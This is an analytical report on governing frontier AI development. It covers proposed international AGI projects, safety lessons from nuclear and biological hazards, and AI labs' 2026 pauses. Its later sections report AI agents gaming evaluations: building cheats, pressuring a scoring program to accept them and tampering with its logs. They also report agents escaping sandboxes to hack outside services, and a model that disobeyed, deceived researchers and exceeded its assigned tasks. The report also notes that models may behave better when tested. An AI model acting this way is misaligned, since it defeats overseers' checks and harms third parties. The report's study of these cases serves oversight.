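Belfield expects an AI partnership to work like the F-35 fighter programme. The United States would consult its partners but not give them votes, because voting would risk gridlock or the United States being outvoted.

The F-35 program suggests that joint projects can be both slow and hasty. The Pentagon began buying the aircraft in 2007, long before pilots had finished testing them. In 2012 Frank Kendall, then its acting head of procurement, called the decision to start production so early "acquisition malpractice". The Pentagon did not formally approve full-rate production until March 2024. By then Lockheed Martin had delivered about 1,000 aircraft and had to modify many of the older ones. The partner countries had little reason to object, because their factories were making parts and their air forces were waiting for deliveries.

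Turkey is the only partner to have left the F-35 fighter programme. The United States expelled it in 2019 for buying a Russian air-defence system that might have collected information about the aircraft. An AI partnership would also have to worry about leaks. Otherwise the F-35 is a poor guide to catastrophic risk, because a badly tested aircraft endangers only its pilot and the people below, and commanders can ground the rest of the fleet.

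### Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought's January 2026 note adapts Intelsat's voting rules to AI. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the supply of advanced chips. Other countries, including China, could join later. The project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI, and members would agree not to train frontier models elsewhere without permission.

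The project's main purpose is to create at least a temporary monopoly, so that it can slow down when AI starts to speed up its own development. The note's author thinks even pauses of a few months could be hugely valuable. To get far enough ahead, the project would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. This would bring AGI sooner, which the author accepts in return for more control over when to stop and start. This is partly because AI systems that can do research could take on much of the safety work, so time is more valuable after they exist than before.

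The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, enough to win ordinary decisions alone. The author considers this necessary to secure American participation. Major decisions would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States would need the support of at least five of the eight other founders. The draft treaty in the newsletter edition, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, mentions only the two-thirds of votes. Companies may buy up to 23 percent of the shares but cannot vote. If they bought the full 23 percent and only the remaining shares counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, just over two-thirds, and under the draft treaty could win major decisions alone too.

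The treaty's list of major decisions includes hiring a developer, limiting what values it may give the AI, deploying a model and releasing its weights, but not starting or stopping a training run. Suppose each of the nine founders independently has a 0.3 probability of objecting. If a training run is an ordinary decision, it goes ahead 70 percent of the time, as it would without the allies. A deployment that needs the United States and five others goes ahead 56 percent of the time. The allies therefore have the least influence over training, which could cause a loss of control before anyone deploys the model. The treaty does require the project to follow a responsible scaling policy, which ties more capable models to stronger safeguards and needs approval by two-thirds of the votes. A strict policy could address this, but nobody has written one.

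The design would also put half of the computing power in the United States and half in other founding countries, and give the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches for the data centres. The developers' model weights would be encrypted and divided among the nine founders, six of whom would have to agree to decrypt them. These measures are meant to prevent the United States from seizing the project once it has AGI, but they could also help to stop a dangerous system. It is unclear from the note whether one founder could use the switches alone, in which case the default in a disagreement would be to stop.

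The author admits that Washington might refuse such switches and suggests instead that each founder own some of the chips and be able to destroy its own. A small ally could then damage a run but probably not end it. Splitting the weights also has limits, because a model normally has to be decrypted before it can be used, and someone could steal it then.

To discourage outsiders from racing, the project would offer them cheap access to AI, a share of the profits and a promise not to violate their sovereignty if they did not train frontier models themselves. It would cut off AI-related trade with countries that refused. China might find the offer attractive if it expected to lose the race, but threatening to exclude it from a project with an American majority could equally make it more hostile.

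Forethought tentatively prefers this plan to a purely American project or regulated companies, but warns that its extra bureaucracy could let competitors catch up or lead to incompetent handling of a dangerous system. The author has since become more hesitant, explaining in a footnote that AI may speed up its own development less dramatically than the author had thought, and that ordinary commercial incentives may be more likely to lead to a solution to alignment. Both changes weaken the case for such an unusual institution.

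### Europe's "CERN for AI"

European leaders have gone further than anyone else in founding joint AI projects, though not yet at the frontier. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen promised a "CERN for AI" in July 2024. According to Science|Business, the Commission intends to keep that promise through RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe. RAISE is a "virtual institute" that links researchers across the continent, without a central laboratory like CERN's. It supports basic AI research and the use of AI in other sciences.

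The RAISE pilot began in November 2025 with €107 million, according to CEPIS's *EU Launches €107 Million RAISE Pilot to Boost AI-Driven Scientific Research*. It was still a pilot in June 2026, when ERA Portal Austria advertised for scientists to help steer it in *Commission seeks experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board*. The Centre for Future Generations warned in *The RAISE trilemma* that without more focus the project could become "everything and nothing at once". The think tank wants a central hub for foundational research as well as a network.

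The Commission is also trying to get large models and data centres built. In February 2026 it launched a competition that will fund one project to train a frontier model (European Commission, *Turning strategy into action*, 2026). In July it invited bids for up to seven AI "gigafactories", which are very large computing centres. Stan noted in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (2026) that only about €1 billion of the €30 billion was committed and that the chips would be American.

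The plan closest to a consortium is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the European Commission on 2 December as a non-profit laboratory with private partners. According to *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), from the Élysée, the French president's office, EFAI will start with more than €1 billion, including €800 million over five years from private founders such as the chip company AMD. The states plan to add 100 million hours of chip time a year. They still need approval for EFAI's legal form, and work is expected to begin in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

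A hundred million chip-hours a year is a lot for a research institute but very little for a frontier developer such as Anthropic, which raised $81.3 billion in one share sale. It is equivalent to about 11,400 chips running constantly. If they were Nvidia H100s working at 40 percent of their peak speed, they would perform about 1.4 × 10²⁶ calculations in a year, a seventh of the amount at which Forethought's draft treaty would require permission for a single training run. Newer chips could perform several times more.

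EFAI's founders want to keep talented researchers in Europe, create start-ups and reduce dependence on foreign technology, which are the motives of countries trying to catch up. The day after the launch, at the same Paris meeting, President Macron said of Europe's wider AI effort that "we can win this race", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*. The laboratory's commitment to open science would make it hard for one member to hide a dangerous result from the others, but developers who have made no promise to be careful could also use any helpful discovery it publishes.

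## What do other hazardous technologies show about state and private operators?

Governments and companies both run power stations, hospitals and waterworks, often under the same laws. These facilities are much less dangerous than frontier AI, but there are thousands of them, so researchers can compare public and private operators doing the same job. The evidence on greater hazards, such as nuclear weapons, comes from a handful of cases, and most of the operators were governments.

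### Public and private polluters

In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro (2016) examined how well public and private facilities in the United States obeyed two federal laws. For the Clean Air Act, they used records from 2000 to 2011 on 3,102 power plants (11 percent public) and 1,009 hospitals (18 percent public). For the Safe Drinking Water Act, they used records from 2010 to 2013 on 4,277 water utilities (89 percent public). They allowed for differences in size, location, past violations, and the income and ethnic make-up of the surrounding county.

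Public facilities broke both laws more often.

| Violation | Average for all facilities | Public compared with private |
|---|---|---|
| Air: out of compliance during the year | 11% of facilities | 9% more likely |
| Air: high-priority violation | 5% of facilities | 20% more likely |
| Water: health violations | 0.15 per utility per year | 14% more |
| Water: monitoring violations | 0.69 per utility per year | 29% more |

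These differences are modest. A 20 percent increase on a 5 percent risk adds only one percentage point. When Konisky and Teodoro extended the air analysis to other types of facilities, public facilities still did worse, but the gap was no longer statistically significant.

Regulators were also about 20 percent less likely to fine a public power plant or hospital for breaking the air law than a private one. They seemed slightly less likely to impose other penalties on public facilities too, but those differences could be due to chance.

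Konisky and Teodoro explain the results by arguing that public bodies have more trouble paying for compliance and less to lose by breaking the law. A company can often pass the cost of new equipment on to its customers, while the manager of a public utility may need politicians to approve higher charges. Public bodies are also harder to punish. A regulator that fines a town's waterworks is taking money from the people it is supposed to protect, and it can hardly close the only water supply. Public bodies have political allies as well. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of legal and administrative battles over the Tellico Dam, then obtained an exemption from Congress.

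The part about money may not apply to a national AI project, which would probably have a generous budget. The part about punishment applies more strongly, because a regulator would find it even harder to fine or close a project that the president considered vital to national security. The largest gap in the table, in monitoring violations, is also the most relevant to outside scrutiny. Utilities commit these violations when they fail to take samples, analyse them properly or report the results, and such failures depend more on managers than on local water quality.

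None of this shows that selling public facilities would make them safer. In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), Konisky warned that privatisation can reduce accountability and suggested that stronger incentives and more help for public bodies might work instead.

### When nuclear plants had to compete

Around 2001, as states opened their electricity markets to competition, utilities with state-regulated prices sold about half of America's nuclear reactors to companies that sold power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

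*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared the change in safety at the reactors that were sold with the change at those that were not. This method, called difference-in-differences, prevents a nationwide improvement from looking like an effect of the sales. The sold reactors had fewer fires, fewer sudden power changes caused by malfunctions and fewer serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. They also generated more electricity.

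The improvement in safety may have been small or non-existent. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods. They found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns, and it was not statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a reply the same year. Neither side found that competition had made the plants less safe.

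The explanation is probably that unsafe reactors are unprofitable. A 1,000-megawatt reactor selling power at $40 a megawatt-hour earns $960,000 a day, and nothing while it is shut. An outage mattered less to a regulated utility, because the state set its prices to cover its costs. A company selling at market prices had more reason to maintain its equipment, which would improve both output and safety.

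Hausman stresses that this depends on a regulator that can shut down unsafe plants. Without one, an owner could make more money by running a faulty reactor than by stopping to repair it. Owners might also skip repairs at a plant that was about to close. Because limited liability caps their losses, owners have too little reason to prevent a catastrophe even at a profitable plant. The data on fires and shutdowns measure that risk only indirectly.

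The study provides little evidence about state ownership, because investors owned the utilities that sold the reactors (Karney 2019, *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation*). The sales replaced one kind of private operator with another, so they are better evidence about competition. They suggest that competition need not harm safety if accidents are expensive for the owner and a regulator can stop the work.

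### Could the bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942, a small group of physicists met at Berkeley to discuss nuclear weapons. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether an atomic explosion could fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. Fusion releases energy, so if it heated the surrounding air quickly enough, the reaction might spread around the world. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon lead the Los Alamos laboratory, reported the danger to his superior, Arthur Compton.

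Hans Bethe, another member of the group, calculated that such a reaction was extremely unlikely. Burning air would lose heat faster than fusion could replace it. In an interview in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (2015), Bethe said that Emil Konopinski, a physicist at Los Alamos, later confirmed his result in much more detail.

The warning reached senior people quickly, and they took it seriously. But checking it took only a few physicists' time, and the project did not have to wait for the answer. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Compton and Oppenheimer thought the danger of a German bomb meant they had to continue the work while they assessed the risk. The answer was reassuring, so nobody learned whether they would have stopped after a worrying one.

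Compton's supposed limit on the risk of igniting the air, which people sometimes cite as a model for AI, is unreliable. It comes from a 1959 magazine interview. Horgan gives it as slightly less than one in three million, and Nautilus as three in one million, about nine times higher. Bethe said that the interviewer had completely misunderstood Compton and that there was no chance of ignition.

Ord (2022) argues in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that wartime secrecy prevented any outside review, and that the scientists wanted the bomb to work. The scientists were also capable of serious mistakes. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield 5 megatons, but it yielded three times as much because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not add to the yield.

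A possible error in a calculation can matter more than the risk it gives. Suppose that the chance of disaster is one in three million if the physicists are right, that there is a 1 percent chance they are wrong, and that disaster would then have a chance of one in a thousand. (The last two figures are invented.) The total risk is

0.99 × 1/3,000,000 + 0.01 × 1/1,000 ≈ 1/97,000,

about 30 times the original estimate. Ord suggests that the project could have asked a separate team to repeat the analysis, and a "red team" to make the strongest case against proceeding. It could have done both without telling anyone outside the project.

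### Accidents in the American nuclear arsenal

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested two theories of accidents against the history of the American nuclear arsenal. High reliability theory holds that an organisation can run a hazardous technology very safely if it puts safety first, installs backups, trains constantly and learns from its mistakes. Normal accidents theory holds that serious accidents are inevitable in complex systems where one failure quickly leads to another. On this view, safety competes with other goals, backups add complexity, and people hide mistakes to avoid blame.

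*A Limit to Safety* (Borrie, 2014) reports Sagan's finding that the US nuclear arsenal had all the features described by the second theory. The arsenal should have been a good case for the first theory, since the armed forces had money, discipline and every reason to fear an accident. In 1961, two four-megaton bombs fell from a B-52 over Goldsboro, North Carolina. One began to detonate, and all its safeguards failed except a single low-voltage switch, which prevented the explosion.

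In the 1970s, engineers at Sandia National Laboratories proposed better safety devices for warheads. The Air Force resisted because it wanted to spend the money on new weapons. Some officers also feared that the devices would make the weapons less ready for use, as Sagan explained in *On the Brink* in The American Scholar. The engineers eventually persuaded senior Pentagon officials to overrule the Air Force. Sandia worked for the civilian agency responsible for warheads, so its engineers' careers did not depend on Air Force generals and they could keep arguing.

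An accident near Damascus, Arkansas, in 1980 strengthened their case. A repairman dropped a wrench socket into the silo of a Titan II missile. The socket fell about 70 feet and punctured the missile, which leaked fuel and later exploded, throwing its nine-megaton warhead out of the silo. The warhead did not detonate, but an airman, David Livingston, died. The Air Force blamed Livingston for switching on a fan, and its civilian head said the Titan was "perfectly safe". Borrie notes that the United States had kept these ageing missiles partly as bargaining chips for arms talks with the Soviet Union.

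Extra precautions can also make people careless. In August 2007 a bomber crew flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana without knowing it. Everyone had assumed somebody else would check the missiles. For more than 24 hours, the missiles had none of the special guards that nuclear weapons require. Sagan says each added safeguard makes a system more complex and can give its operators false confidence.

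No nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. This is only partly reassuring, because a dangerous system can go a long time without an accident. Even if the chance of an accidental detonation had been 1 percent every year, there would have been a 45 percent chance of going 80 years without one.

### The anthrax release at Sverdlovsk

Beginning in April 1979, anthrax killed more than 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while American intelligence agencies suspected a leak from a military laboratory called Compound 19.

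The American agencies were right that the anthrax had come from the laboratory. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (Meselson et al., 1994) mapped where the victims had lived and worked. Most had been in a narrow strip running south from the laboratory to the edge of the city, and livestock had died further along the same line. The strip matched the direction of the wind shortly before the outbreak. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet weapons programme, later wrote that workers had removed a clogged filter and the next shift had started the machinery without replacing it.

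Any laboratory might forget a filter, but the cover-up had more to do with this laboratory's purpose. Brickley's *Matthew Meselson* explains that it was developing biological weapons in violation of an international agreement. The government could not admit the accident without admitting the programme. Secret police confiscated hospital records, and foreign investigators could not visit the city. As a result, the government suffered little public blame at the time, and scientists elsewhere could not learn from the mistake.

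Secrecy also made the truth harder to believe. Matthew Meselson, who led the later investigation, at first doubted the American explanation. According to the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, his doubts probably grew when the same intelligence agencies made accusations about toxins called "yellow rain" that turned out to be unsubstantiated. Meselson's team could visit only after the Soviet Union collapsed and President Boris Yeltsin let them in. Some Russian officials still insist on the meat story, according to The National Interest's *The Story of the Deadly Anthrax Outbreak*.

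### The US Navy's reactors

The US Navy has operated reactors since its first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, went to sea in 1955. It says its ships have accumulated more than 7,000 years of reactor operation without a reactor accident. The programme was military, had many secrets and faced a Soviet rival, so those conditions do not always produce a bad safety record.

Admiral Hyman Rickover, who led the programme until 1982, gave one office responsibility for each reactor from design to disposal, so a manager who accepted a poor design could not leave the consequences to somebody else. Rickover personally interviewed every officer who wanted to join, and the representatives he put in shipyards reported directly to headquarters. The director now serves for eight years and answers to both the Navy and the Department of Energy, so an admiral who wants a ship back at sea can't simply replace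 a director who says its reactor is not ready.

The US Navy also had a lot to lose. A reactor accident could have killed a crew, sunk an expensive ship and led foreign governments to close their ports to nuclear vessels. But the Soviet Navy also put its crews beside reactors, and its record was much worse. In 1961 the cooling system failed on the submarine K-19, which the Soviet Union had built in a hurry to catch up with the Americans. Eight men died of radiation within weeks. Another nine died after a reactor accident on another submarine in 1968, and an explosion during refuelling killed ten people in 1985. Both navies were state-owned and preparing for the same war, so something other than ownership must explain the difference, such as how much power safety officials had to delay a ship.

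The American record has some flaws. The submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963, killing 129 people, probably because a burst pipe led to an automatic reactor shutdown that left the vessel without enough power to reach the surface. The reactor worked as designed, but the submarine as a whole was unsafe. The Navy then made reactor restarts faster and introduced stricter checks on submarine hulls and pipes. Much of the evidence for the Navy's record also comes from the Navy itself, because its reactors do not need a civilian licence. The civilian regulator reviews new designs only as an adviser.

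### Reactor owners police one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted. It released little radiation, but the clean-up cost about $1 billion and the accident turned many Americans against nuclear power, so one company's failure hurt every reactor owner. That December the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect its members' plants. Its first head, Eugene Wilkinson, had been the first captain of the *Nautilus*, the US Navy's first nuclear submarine.

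The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends a team, including staff from other companies, to each nuclear plant about every two years. INPO grades the plant and reveals the grades to the industry's chief executives at a private meeting, where a bad grade is embarrassing. Insurers also use the grades to set premiums.

Nuclear reactor owners had a direct financial interest in one another's safety. Dubin and Rothwell (1987), in *Preparing for the Improbable*, put the accident cover required by federal law at about $660 million. Most of this would have come from a charge on every reactor owner after an accident at any plant. The arrangement also capped each company's liability, which weakened its incentive to be careful.

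Peer pressure was not always enough, and INPO had no power to stop a plant from selling electricity. It criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator with that power, shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's president then told the plant owner's board that its managers were to blame, and the company's two top executives left within months.

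Emergency shutdowns per reactor fell from about seven in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the end of the 1990s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but it is hard to say how much because the regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. INPO keeps its grades confidential, so the public cannot easily judge its contribution.

### Which conditions matter most?

Governments have some of the worst safety records with hazardous technologies partly because they do some of the most dangerous work. No company has been in charge of a nuclear arsenal, so nobody knows whether one would have handled it better. Private ownership does not guarantee safety. In 2008 engineers at the Tokyo Electric Power Company estimated that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could hit its Fukushima plant, and managers asked for further study instead of building new defences. Three reactors melted down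 after a tsunami in 2011. The plant's regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

The good cases differ most consistently from the bad ones in whether someone who did not need the output could stop the work. The US nuclear regulator had this power over private plants, and the French regulator had it over ITER. The director of naval reactors had a similar power within the government. Sandia's engineers could only persuade, which took years. An independent official can therefore be an effective check inside a state, but only if the people who want the weapon or the submarine cannot easily overrule or replace that official.

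The cost of an accident to the operator also matters, but only if managers expect to pay it. Tokyo Electric had an enormous amount to lose, but it put off deciding on a sea wall because the tsunami seemed unlikely and the wall would have been a large immediate expense. Reactor outages change behaviour more because they happen often enough for managers to see the losses in the current year's accounts.

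Secrecy did the most damage where it kept out people who might have found a mistake or punished one. The US Navy kept its reactor designs secret from foreigners but kept several lines of reporting inside the government. The physicists who checked whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere had fewer independent reviewers, and the authorities at Sverdlovsk used secrecy to protect themselves after the anthrax leak. Urgency adds to the danger because each delay seems to help the enemy, as happened with the Soviet submarine K-19. However, the American naval reactor program also had a Soviet rival, so a strong safety authority can apparently withstand considerable pressure.

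These cases are few, and people remember them because they were unusually good or bad, so they are more useful for showing how safety can fail than for predicting how often it will.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The market rewards nuclear plants for running steadily on a design their engineers understand, but it rewards frontier AI developers for building something new. An AI company may therefore make its current models reliable for the same reason that reactor owners maintain their pumps, while taking more risk with its next training run. A reactor owner gains output by preventing a breakdown, whereas an AI company that delays a training run loses time to its rivals.

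INPO's members also had less to lose by helping one another than AI companies would. Most were local monopolies in 1979, so a utility in Ohio could explain a safety problem to one in Georgia without losing customers. AI companies compete for the same customers and guard many of the details that an inspector from a rival would want to see.

Physicists could investigate whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere because they already understood much about how nuclei collide and how hot gas loses energy. AI researchers have no comparable theory of when a system will escape control. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* describes a proposal by the physicist Max Tegmark and three students for developers to calculate the probability of such an escape before building highly advanced AI. The calculation could expose weak assumptions, but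 a precise answer would be much less trustworthy than Bethe's answer about the atmosphere.

Ord pointed out three differences from the Manhattan Project: new technologies such as AI were not weapons, companies might do more of the work, and the world was not on the brink of total war. Those differences made a wartime race less likely in 2022. They would be smaller if a government took over frontier AI for military purposes, so the Manhattan Project is a better comparison for a national project than for today's companies.

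Operators of older technologies could also learn from accidents that were bad but survivable. Engineers could study thousands of reactor shutdowns, and Three Mile Island frightened the nuclear industry but did not destroy it. AI developers can learn from models that misbehave in small ways, but these may be a poor guide to a system capable enough to resist correction, and people might not recover from the first serious failure of such a system.

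An AI system that can tell a test from ordinary use might behave better during the test, which a reactor cannot do, so a long run of good results is weaker evidence about AI than about a reactor. AI failures could also be harder to reconstruct. Meselson's team traced the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak to a laboratory leak using victims' addresses and old weather records, 13 years later and without the laboratory's help. If a model sabotaged its developer's research, most of the evidence would be on the developer's own computers.

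## Who in AI has slowed down when it was costly?

OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted work on new models in the second half of 2026 and gave safety as the reason. Most of these interruptions came after AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers, when carrying on would have been embarrassing. Close to a catastrophe, whoever is in the lead may have to stop because of a warning, before anything has visibly gone wrong, and there is much less evidence of anyone doing that.

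### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause training if its models became more capable than it could control. It rolled back the promise in a February 2026 update to its responsible scaling policy, according to Axios's *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company argued that the world might end up less safe if one developer paused while the others continued.

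Anthropic had written the promise itself and could rewrite it, so the main penalty for doing so was criticism.

The argument for withdrawing it is stronger than it may sound. In Gan's race model, a lab that slows down alone still lowers the risk somewhat, but all the labs in that model are equally careful. If the one that slows is the most careful, it may hand the lead to somebody worse. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), put rough numbers on this. Suppose that things have an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic develops the technology quickly and a 60 percent chance if anyone else does. Suppose also (this figure is invented) that Anthropic has an even chance of finishing first. The overall chance of a good outcome is then

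0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 60% = 70%,

and it falls to 60 percent if Anthropic stops.

A delay is less drastic than a stop, however. If a delay cut Anthropic's chance of finishing first to 40 percent, but the extra work raised its own chance of success to 85 percent, the total would be

0.4 × 85% + 0.6 × 60% = 70%,

which is no worse than before. Any larger gain in safety would make the delay worthwhile. So the case against stopping alone is not a case against ever slowing down alone. It is also a case that every company can make for itself, since most managers probably believe that they are more careful than their rivals.

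### The warnings at OpenAI

Two OpenAI employees emailed senior executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said the company added no security measures. The New York Times saw the messages, and Business Standard reprinted its account as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

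In July 2026, OpenAI's models hacked five services, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The hacking began with a test in which OpenAI put each AI agent in its own sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and set it to work on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with the chief scientist of Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they learned from a total of six days at OpenAI's offices.

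The agents were using an unapproved shared message board. According to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026), roughly 1,200 of them used it in the week of 7 to 13 July. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked on all the exercises. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with its logs. Mowshowitz adds in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had been training models for months while they had access to such a board, and discovered it only after the attack on Hugging Face.

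Better monitoring might have alerted the board earlier. The case is useful because OpenAI's executives faced the choice directly. Their staff had told them about a specific weakness that would take time to fix, but there had not yet been an accident they could cite as a reason for delay, and they chose to keep to the schedule.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that the company never meant to release, so a rule that applied only to products would not have covered it.

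OpenAI disputes that it neglects safety. A spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that it takes every report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns, but accepted that it needed to improve faster. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the New York Times report, includes his reply. It also reports that OpenAI's systems had tried to break into organisations without instructions more than a dozen times.

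In October three more employees said that OpenAI had fired them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI told NPR that it had dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). Outsiders can't tell who is right, but the public dispute may discourage other employees from giving warnings.

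### What OpenAI stopped afterwards

In early August, after the attack, OpenAI said it would delay Astra, its next major model, because of the model's hacking abilities. Axios wrote that this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models for that reason. A White House official said the company had "voluntarily informed" the government, so the government does not seem to have ordered the delay.

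Later that month OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release. This stage of training rewards a model for doing tasks well. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research environments and expand monitoring. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in its safety framework. Fortune (2026) reported that the largest planned runs remained on hold after the two weeks, while smaller ones continued.

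OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, about a month after announcing the delay, and two more models later that month. At the end of September it cancelled the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model had disobeyed instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks.

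The cancellation is the best evidence that OpenAI has shown restraint. The company expected the new version to be much better at working without human help, which customers will pay for, and it gave up a release only weeks away. But few businesses would want an agent that exceeds its permissions, so a company that cared only about sales might have cancelled it too. OpenAI could also start training a successor right away.

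OpenAI's postponed share offering is much weaker evidence. Altman gave safety as the reason for ruling out a 2026 offering, but the company had been leaning towards 2027 since June for ordinary financial reasons (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). SpaceX's shares had jumped and then tumbled after its offering, and markets were unsettled. Waiting may protect OpenAI from some shareholder pressure, but it doesn't slow the development of any model.

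### What Anthropic stopped

Anthropic also halted training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, one of which, made public in late July, involved unauthorised actions by its Mythos 5 model. The company disclosed the pause in September (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). It had withdrawn its pledge to pause only months earlier, so at least in this case it did some of what the pledge was for without being bound by it.

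By the end of November, Anthropic had accepted three further delays. It paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests. It also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened monitoring. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei calling these delays "costly". The restriction on employees is more relevant to loss of control than the pause in releases.

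In the third delay, Anthropic moved pretraining for its next generation from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said the company wanted at least six weeks to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and would wait longer if the work was not finished. He also said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision.

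If that is right, this is the clearest case so far of a leading developer slowing down before an accident forced it to. Mowshowitz read Anthropic's October prospectus to mean that the company would slow frontier development only if the whole industry did, and this slowdown goes a little beyond that.

It is harder to judge how much Anthropic lost by delaying. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would spend the time on later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that faking such a public claim would be risky because an employee would probably expose it. Dearnaley pointed out that OpenAI had lost about the same amount of time to its own safety problems that autumn, which would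 mean that Anthropic gave up little of its lead.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares opened about 7 percent higher after the announcement. If looking careful earned Anthropic at least as much as the delay cost, a careless company might have delayed too. But one morning's trading is poor evidence that it earned that much, and rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption could also have moved the price.

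In what it described as an experiment, Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making later models more capable.

### Six weeks, or three days?

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, estimated how much these measures would slow the technology itself. They used a numerical model of how AI speeds up its own development to compare when certain milestones arrive with and without each policy. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

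The figure is so low because Anthropic's research continues while the training run waits. Its staff and existing models can keep finding better training methods, which the run can use when it starts. Amodei and Lifland can therefore both be right. Selling a new model six weeks late may cost Anthropic a lot of money, even though the most dangerous systems arrive almost as soon as they would have without the delay.

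Waiting periods do better in the same model, because they interfere with the process by which each AI system helps to build the next.

| Wait before a new model can help to improve its successors | Median delay until AI can do all AI research | Median delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, Anthropic's experiment | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, Amodei's proposal for a law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

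The estimates assume that developers keep to the wait for as long as AI is speeding up its own development. Lifland also assumed that the longer wait began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model, which he called generous. All the figures are medians of very wide ranges.

The AI Futures Project wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, so it was unlikely to consider six weeks enough. Still, it viewed the 14-day wait more favourably than some others did, calling it "non-negligible" and useful practice. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had earlier compared Amodei's plan to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the 50 to 85. If rapid self-improvement took six more generations of Claude to reach a critical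 level, as he supposed, the 14-day waits would add at most 84 days in total.

In the September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) said that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time for alignment. Amodei thought calls for a pause had made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time could hardly act in the world or deceive anyone, which left little to study. Today's models can do both. Even if the six-week delay postponed critical capabilities by a full six weeks, it would provide between 6 and 12 percent of the time Amodei hoped for.

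The six-week delay could still bring a large benefit if it helps Anthropic prevent somebody from stealing its next model. But the delay is better evidence of what the company will do for security and alignment when the sacrifice is moderate than of whether it would give up its lead.

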